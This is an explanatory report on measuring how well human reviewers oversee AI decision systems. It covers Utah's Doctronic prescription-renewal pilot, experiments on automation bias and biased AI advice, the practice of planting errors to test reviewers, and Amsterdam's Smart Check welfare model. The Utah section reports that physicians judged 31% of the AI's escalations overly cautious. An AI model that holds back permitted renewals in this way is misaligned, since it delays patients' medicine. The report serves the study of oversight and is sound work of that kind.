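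| Reviewer A rejects | 40 | 10 |

By chance, both reviewers would approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of decisions and both would reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so pₑ is 90.5%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16. It is this low because each reviewer rejected 50 decisions but only 10 of those were the same, as the table shows, which is very little agreement if the review is meant to find wrong decisions.

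Careful reviewers can still have a low kappa. Suppose that only 1% of decisions are wrong, and that each reviewer independently catches 90% of those and wrongly objects to 4% of the sound ones. Their kappa would also be about 0.16. Most of their objections would be mistaken because sound decisions are so common. Each reviewer would object to about 49 decisions in 1,000, and only 9 of those decisions would be wrong. In that situation, the agency needs adjudication more than it needs better reviewers.

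Kappa therefore depends on how common errors are. Two reviewers who each approve half the cases and agree on 92% have a kappa of 0.84. An organisation should publish the whole table alongside kappa so that readers can see which kind of disagreement produced it. Kappa also cannot reveal mistakes that both reviewers make.

### Correcting an automatic grader with a human sample

Expert review is slow, so an organisation may want a language model to grade every decision instead. The grader will make mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to correct for them:

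estimated error rate = grader's rate on all cases + (humans' rate − grader's rate, both on the sample)

Suppose the grader finds errors in 6% of all decisions. In a random sample that humans also review, it finds errors in 5% and the humans find them in 8%. The grader's rate on the sample is therefore 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all decisions is 6 + 3 = 9%.

The estimate is higher than the humans' figure of 8% because the sample was slightly easier than usual. The grader found errors in 5% of the sample but in 6% of all decisions, so the method adds one percentage point to the humans' figure, giving 9%.

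The gain in precision depends on how closely the grader's judgments match the humans'. Suppose the grader reviews 20,000 decisions and humans review 500 of them, in which the humans find 40 errors and the grader finds 25. If both find 20 of the same errors, the 95% margin of error is ±2.0 points, compared with ±2.4 for the human sample alone. Without the grader, the agency would have to review about 730 decisions to reach ±2.0. If both find only 5 of the same errors, the margin is ±2.9 points, and the agency would do better to ignore the grader. More refined versions of the method avoid this loss by giving a poor grader less weight.

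The human sample must be random, or weighted as described above. It should also be separate from the cases used to train or adjust the grader, because the grader would perform better on those cases than on others. The method treats the human verdicts as correct, so it will reproduce any error that the reviewers share. A correction that is right on average may be wrong for a particular group, so comparing groups requires a human sample from each.

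### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. State law normally reserves this task for licensed professionals, but a Utah programme suspends such rules for companies testing AI. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title.

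A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of a medicine they already take. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about the medicine's effectiveness and side effects, and about the patient's allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses. It either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It is not allowed to change a dose, start a new medicine or renew controlled drugs. The program covers 191 common medicines, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

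The agreement sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Published accounts differ on what the figure of 250 covers. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* applies it to each class of drug, so the AI would have to pass 250 reviews in a class before it could renew drugs in that class on its own. The agreement applies it to the first 250 patients overall. Its drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 reviews in each would come to at least 2,250. Because the agreement counts patients, someone who renews three medicines counts once, and the number of renewals reviewed may exceed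 250.

The sources also conflict on Phase Two. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a sample of 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

The agreement names several benchmarks, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. For a similar pilot with a company called Legion, the state required agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage. If physicians agreed with an AI 99% of the time in the long run, it would have about an 89% chance of passing that stage. If they agreed 97% of the time, it would still have about a 13% chance.

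### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it went live. In a letter of 20 April, it strongly recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. It argued that each refill needs a clinical judgement about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgement may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years.

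The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the company had to report every month, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board, 11 of whose 14 members had signed the letter, to look at the data on agreement between the AI and physicians.

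The reply is reasonable for Phase One, but the board's objection applies mainly to the period afterward, when the AI will issue renewals before any physician has seen them. Judging whether that is safe depends on what the Phase One reviews can show. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently, and it asked for independent validation before any move to autonomous renewal.

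### The first results

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician affirmed 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm the drug was still suitable, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then looked at those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate.

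The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious. If those percentages apply to all the escalations, the results before the second review look like this for every 1,000 requests.

| | Physician found enough to renew | Physician thought the case needed more |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
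| AI escalated the request | 87 | 193 |

The AI and the first physician agreed on about 85% of requests, far more than expected by chance (kappa about 0.61). When the AI disagreed with physicians, it was most often too cautious, which delays medicine but is less dangerous than renewing a prescription that should have been refused. Fierce Healthcare quotes a co-founder of Doctronic as saying that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. If it does, the earlier results will no longer describe the system in use.

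A stricter review might have found less agreement between the physicians and the AI. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and although nothing suggests that they judged dishonestly, Doctronic benefits commercially if the pilot advances. They also saw the AI's recommendation before giving their verdicts. Physicians have good reason to read everything the AI produced when their job is to protect patients, but doing so makes their verdicts a weaker reference standard. The state could assign the jobs of protecting patients and evaluating the AI to different people, with outside reviewers later judging a sample of the same requests without seeing the AI's answer.

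The second review was also one-sided, because it covered only the cases in which the first physician had declined to affirm a renewal. Suppose, for example, that 60 of every 1,000 recommended renewals are inappropriate, and that each physician independently catches 60% of those and wrongly objects to 6% of the others. The first physician objects to 92 renewals, so the agreement rate is 91%. The second upholds only 25 of those objections, and the published rate rises to 97.5%, although only 94% of the renewals were appropriate. The second physician never sees the 24 inappropriate renewals that the first approved. The true figure in Utah could also be above 97%, if most of the remaining objections were mistaken. To find out, the company would need to send some of the affirmed renewals to a second physician too.

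A more basic limit is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. They could see whether the AI reasoned well from a patient's answers, but not whether the patient had failed to mention newly diagnosed kidney disease. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed information that may be in a full medical record but missing from a pharmacy record, including laboratory results, new diagnoses and notes that another doctor has stopped a drug. It conceded that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommended that patients be encouraged, but not required, to share their records, partly because doctors and pharmacists also often renew prescriptions without full records.

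That is a fair argument about whether to allow the service, but it does not make the agreement rate a better measure of safety. Reviewers could obtain the full records of a small random sample of patients and count how often the records would have changed the decision.

The sample is also small, as Fierce Healthcare notes. If the results covered 250 requests, 180 of them would be recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would be about 86% to 94%.

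The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. The company used a published scale of medical risk to grade the severity of the disagreements, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the state considered unlikely to harm typical users.

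### What 250 patients can show

The small sample matters most for rare, serious errors. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 0.5% of cases, for example because it mishandles half the patients on a drug that one patient in a hundred takes. A review of 250 cases then has about a 29% chance (0.995²⁵⁰) of including no such error.

Finding no serious errors in 250 cases would therefore be weak reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs in 0.5% of cases, reviewers would need about 600 cases. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every serious error they see. If they recognise only 70%, the chance that 250 reviews reveal no errors when the true rate is 0.5% rises from about 29% to about 42%.

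| Cases reviewed | Chance of including no serious error, if the rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 61% |
| 250 | 29% |
| 600 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

The conflict over Phase Two is therefore important. Physicians are almost certain to see an error of this frequency if they review every decision for 1,000 patients, as the agreement requires, but will more likely than not see no such error if the company samples 10% of those cases.

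In Phase Three, physicians review decisions after the patient has received the medicine. Suppose the system then handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians review 100 of them. On average, they would come across the first serious error after about two months, by which time the system would have made about ten such errors.

The state could learn more from the same number of reviews by stratifying them by risk. With 191 drugs on the list and 250 patients, there would be little more than one patient per drug on average, and the riskier drugs might have none. In response to concerns that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly about particular drugs, the May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and adding screening questions and regular physician visits for people taking certain blood thinners. Experts could see the danger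 by reading the list, but an overall agreement rate was unlikely to reveal it. In later phases, reviewers could check every renewal of a blood thinner and a small share of renewals for hay fever tablets, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

The company also plans to have a language model grade every patient interaction. It could use prediction-powered inference to combine these grades with the monthly physician reviews, provided that it selects the reviewed cases at random. The agreement gives no method for combining them.

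### Where the pilot stands

The pilot has progressed more slowly than Doctronic hoped. In early July, the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). About a month later, seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which physicians check every renewal.

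Oversight has strengthened since the launch. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. The state has since published the first results, started an independent review and set up a joint working group with the medical board.

In October 2026, Utah also approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The announcement included outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots that month. Doctronic's agreement was signed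 in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Unless the state counts from the January launch, the pilot would have needed that extension to continue into November 2026.

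## How often human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Utah's physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they approved or rejected a renewal, so their review protects patients only if they notice when it is wrong. Many organisations rely on the same safeguard. In experiments, wrong advice has often swayed hiring staff, bankers and clinicians, while child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania did better with real cases. An organisation can test its own reviewers by planting errors for them to catch.

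### Telling right from wrong, and deciding when to object

Suppose three caseworkers at the invented benefits agency each review the same 200 recommendations, 100 of them wrong.

| Caseworker | Objects to wrong recommendations | Objects to right recommendations | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Ben | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 75% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
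| Carla | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, but Ana objects on less evidence. Carla is better at this than either of them, since she catches more errors than Ana and makes fewer needless objections.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a statistical method for separating a person's ability from their threshold:

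d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer objects to, and F is the share of right ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and a lower c means the reviewer needs less evidence to object.

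Ana and Ben have the same accuracy only because half the recommendations are wrong. If 50 in 1,000 were wrong, Ana would catch 40 of them and object to 285 sound recommendations, while Ben would catch 35 and object to 190. Whether catching five more errors justifies 95 more mistaken objections depends on how much an error harms the applicant. Training might help Ben tell wrong recommendations from sound ones as well as Carla does, but telling him to be stricter would only make him object more often, as Ana does.

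### Advice can move the threshold without changing accuracy

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested 290 members of the British public on word puzzles. Each participant saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI, three groups received AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and a fifth group could explore the evidence with AI tools that made no recommendation.

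Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their threshold c was 0.19 lower than that of the group without AI when they saw only a recommendation, and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with it. This is a substantial shift, given that the gap between Ana and Ben is 0.32. However, everyone in the experiment was more reluctant to say yes than either Ana or Ben.

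The threshold here is for accepting a claim, whereas Ana's and Ben's thresholds are for objecting to advice. The equivalent in a benefits office would be caseworkers who need less evidence to conclude that an application contains a mistake. They would miss fewer mistakes but wrongly refuse more people. An agency that tracked only overall accuracy might not notice the change, so it should count missed mistakes and wrongful refusals separately.

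Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, because participants who knew more about the task did better at it but did not have different thresholds. The study counted people who were good at word puzzles as experts, so it is weak evidence about doctors or judges.

### Hiring and lending with fair and discriminatory advice

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems partly to protect fundamental rights. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment on whether oversight prevents discrimination. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research body, recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

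The researchers first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money each would pay back. They used the results to train models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models, whose inputs included gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs drawn from the 528 people, with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

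The professionals were as willing to follow the generic, discriminatory advice as the fair advice, even though the researchers had told them which they were getting and that the generic advice might lead them to discriminate. But when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

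The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. The generic AI turned the preference for women into one for men, and its users also discriminated against Italians. Even a weak influence can reverse a small preference if it always favours the same group. For example, if people choose the woman in 53 of 100 pairs and advice switches only six of those choices to the man, the man is chosen in 53 pairs.

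Participants acted on their own preferences even when the AI's advice was fair. Those preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with no AI. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with continuous monitoring and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The experiment did not test whether these measures would help.

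### Clinicians shown biased predictions

An earlier experiment tested whether explanations help people notice biased advice. In a study published in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants between April 2022 and January 2023. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The first two descriptions came without AI and the next six with a model's predictions, according to The Hospitalist.

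University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which clinicians saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on. For a biased model, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

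| Advice | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy far more than the good ones raised it. On these figures, advice without heatmaps would reduce average accuracy if the model were biased for more than about a fifth of patients. Below that level, average accuracy could improve while the affected patients, here the oldest, still received worse diagnoses. With biased predictions, most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

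The heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss, and this improvement was not statistically significant. Jabbour had expected clinicians to see that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image and to disregard it. But a heatmap shows only which parts of the image the model relied on, and the clinician has to work out that those parts are irrelevant and that the prediction is therefore unreliable. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

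Other evidence on this type of explanation is similar. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to only 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The models in Jabbour's experiment are old, and newer ones may give wrong advice less often. But that doesn't make clinicians better at spotting wrong advice, and they may get less practice at it.

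### Do research and fairness explanations help?

Reviewers who research a question themselves may find only reasons to agree with the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a language model was usually but not always correct. In one of their two studies, participants read the model's long answers, researched the questions online, and became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

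In the other study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after a conversation with the model, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the people first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. One reason may be that the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Reading both sides may also have led people to doubt some correct answers, as a stricter threshold would.

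Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a more hopeful result. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole in invented cases based on real criminal records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice plus a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased and against which ethnic group. They treated black and white candidates, and men and women, most similarly when they had the chart.

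The result may differ from Jabbour's because the chart showed the bias explicitly, while clinicians had to infer it from the heatmap. The experiments also measured different things. Jabbour's team measured diagnostic accuracy, and the chart did not improve accuracy either. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions, and they agreed with the AI almost as often with the chart (57%) as without it (59%).

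Another possible explanation, a less encouraging one, is that the gaps shrank because participants made more decisions: 8 alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. Daish and colleagues measured each person's gap as an absolute value, so chance differences in opposite directions could not cancel out. Such gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody is biased. The last column below gives the average gap expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time.

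| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap in accuracy by race, in points | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | about 27 |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 | about 19 |
| AI advice and chart | 32 | 11.1 | about 14 |

The reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that having different numbers of decisions in each condition would not distort the results, but the pattern in the table is hard to reconcile with that. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fairness explanations work. Repeating it with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question cheaply.

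### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Evidence from real decisions is rarer, because it would be unethical to deliberately give false scores to people who protect children. Child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received some incorrect scores by accident. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The county later discovered that a fault had replaced some of the data behind the score with zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

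The software marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all marked cases, but only 57% of those marked in error. They were more likely to override a wrong mark than a correct one, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Some of the families in the wrongly marked cases may have needed a visit for reasons the score did not cover.

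Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Staff could therefore tell the two groups apart, since a change of threshold would have affected all cases with the same displayed score alike. The visits also support this, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

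The staff had paid some attention to the tool. Among cases that deserved the mandatory mark, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners succeeded because they could hear the caller's account and open the original records, which the fault had not affected. The screeners also had time to read those records and had learned to do the job without a score. Staff who start after a tool arrives may not do as well.

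Jabbour's clinicians had the X-rays and laboratory results, so access to the evidence cannot fully explain why some reviewers catch more mistakes than others. But it is probably easier to notice that a family with a thick file has a suspiciously low score than to reject a plausible diagnosis in a difficult case. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that people had probably done well because they knew things the model did not. They expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

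The Allegheny evidence is limited because most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the corrected score is itself a prediction, not the truth about a child's risk. A follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found a slight automation bias in the cases where overriding required a supervisor's approval. Organisations that want reviewers to challenge scores should make overriding a score no harder than accepting it.

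Reviewers can also be hard to mislead because they barely use the advice, but then they gain little from it when it is right. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports, some of which came with a similar risk score. The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle, and explained away scores that contradicted their view. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score.

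### Changing how reviewers work

Having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's keeps the advice from influencing that first verdict, but the evidence that it improves the final decision is mixed, according to Fogliato and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, suggests that one reason is that people tend to keep their first judgement, so they ignore most good advice as well as most bad advice. Experts in the study could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's, some of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. They revised 17% of their ratings where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong.

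Organisations can instead give reviewers the evidence without a recommendation. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence this way had a threshold close to that of people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while people who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds. Reviewing every case like this would take up much of the time that the AI was meant to save, so it makes most sense for the decisions that could do the most harm.

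Reviewers need enough time. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance on advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch (2025) lists stable, healthy and fair working conditions among the measures for adequate oversight. But Recchia and colleagues' participants used their research time and became more confident in wrong answers, so reviewers should spend the time checking evidence that did not come from the AI, such as the original records.

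A better display of an AI's work can save reviewers time without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people check the multi-step work of AI agents. With the usual long log of steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Reviewers' confidence is therefore not good evidence that a new display improves their accuracy.

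The case for rotating reviewers between AI-assisted work and other work is indirect. In two of Benk and Miller's groups, one given only a recommendation and the other a recommendation with an explanation, the threshold fell further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. It did not fall significantly among people without AI. If the same happens over months of casework, regular periods without AI advice might restore a reviewer's own standard. But participants received feedback only on the first ten puzzles, which may have contributed to the change, and the experiment did not test whether thresholds recover once the advice stops.

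### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss by slipping recommendations it knows to be wrong into their normal work. The benefits agency might take closed applications with well-established answers, reverse the recommendation on some of them and mix them with live cases. Reviewers know that the agency does this but not which cases it has altered. The software must keep these cases away from the payment system, so that no real applicant loses money because a reviewer missed a planted error.

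Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real ones in the same period. The estimate is:

real errors in total = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught

This gives 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real errors in total, so the reviewers probably missed about 20. The estimate is rough if the agency plants few errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 72%, which puts the total between 41 and 65. Chance variation in how many real errors the reviewers caught adds further uncertainty.

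The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to see. Planted errors will often be easier to see, because obvious errors are the easiest to invent. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 44% of planted errors overall, but they caught more when the planted rating was further from the correct one. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. If an agency planted only errors as obvious as the four-point ones, but its real errors were as hard to see as the two-point ones, finding 30 real errors would suggest a total of about 55 when the true number was about 103.

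People who plant errors to test reviewers can especially easily overlook missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something rather than inserted a mistake. Human reviewers may have different blind spots, but an agency testing them should remove documents as well as insert wrong figures. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

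The agency can reduce the problem by copying errors that earlier reviews or appeals have uncovered, and by calculating the catch rate separately for each type of error. It should also have independent experts confirm that the planted errors really are errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, which showed doctors safe and unsafe advice about simulated intensive care patients, first had other doctors try the cases. They agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. Errors that nobody has noticed will still be missing from the planted set, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

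A high catch rate can also come from reviewers who object too readily. A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error, so the agency also needs to count objections to sound recommendations. In *EduPanel*, experts wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. When most recommendations are sound, even that rate can produce more false objections than correct ones, so the agency needs to adjudicate the objections before it can say it has found 30 real errors.

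Planted errors can also help train reviewers, because the agency can tell them within days which ones they missed. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they rarely learned whether AI-supported decisions had been right. But the agency should keep planted errors fairly rare. If one recommendation in five is wrong during the test, compared with one in fifty normally, reviewers may become more suspicious and catch a larger share of errors than they usually do.

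## Comparing error rates between groups of people

A reviewer who checks one case at a time can spot a wrong decision but can't tell whether the system makes that mistake more often about migrants than about other people. To find out, an organisation has to compare error rates between groups. Galdón-Clavell notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still rare. One of the best documented is the evaluation of Smart Check, a welfare model that Amsterdam built, tested, corrected and then abandoned.

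### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every new welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigated, without bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

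Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label left room for interpretation, so the model could have learned caseworkers' prejudices along with their knowledge.

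The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags. A needless investigation harms the applicant, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also measured its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly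 flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. A standard version of this technique, included in the software toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018), gives each combination of group and label its own weight:

weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) ÷ combination's share of all cases

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 files from Western nationals, 400 of them worth investigating, and 1,000 from non-Western nationals, 600 of them worth investigating. If the label were unrelated to nationality, each group would have 500 such files. The developers would count each of these files as 500 ÷ 400 = 1.25 files for Western nationals and 500 ÷ 600 = 0.83 for non-Western nationals, and swap the two weights for files not worth investigating. In the weighted training data, half of each group's files would then be worth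 investigating. Amsterdam's weights moved in these directions, but the city did not try to correct for sex or other traits.

After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But the weights equalise labels in old files, which doesn't guarantee equal numbers of wrong flags on new applications, so the city still needed a live test.

That pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time real investigations followed. The bias had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators found problems about as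 often as they had when caseworkers chose the cases.

The city stopped the pilot in November 2023 and shelved the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. It had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Caseworkers resumed the first screening, and the city had not corrected the biases it had measured in their decisions.

### Different measures of the same flags

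Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, before reweighting. The other two rows follow from them.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| Investigation-worthy applications (calculated) | 47.0% | 59.7% | Non-Dutch |
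| Miss rate: share of those that the model did not flag (calculated) | 55.6% | 40.8% | Dutch |

Non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong on their forms were far more likely to be investigated than Dutch applicants with nothing wrong on theirs. Among flagged applications, however, those from Dutch applicants were more likely to have nothing wrong. The gap between the two groups was 4 percentage points by the city's chosen measure and 18 by the false positive rate.

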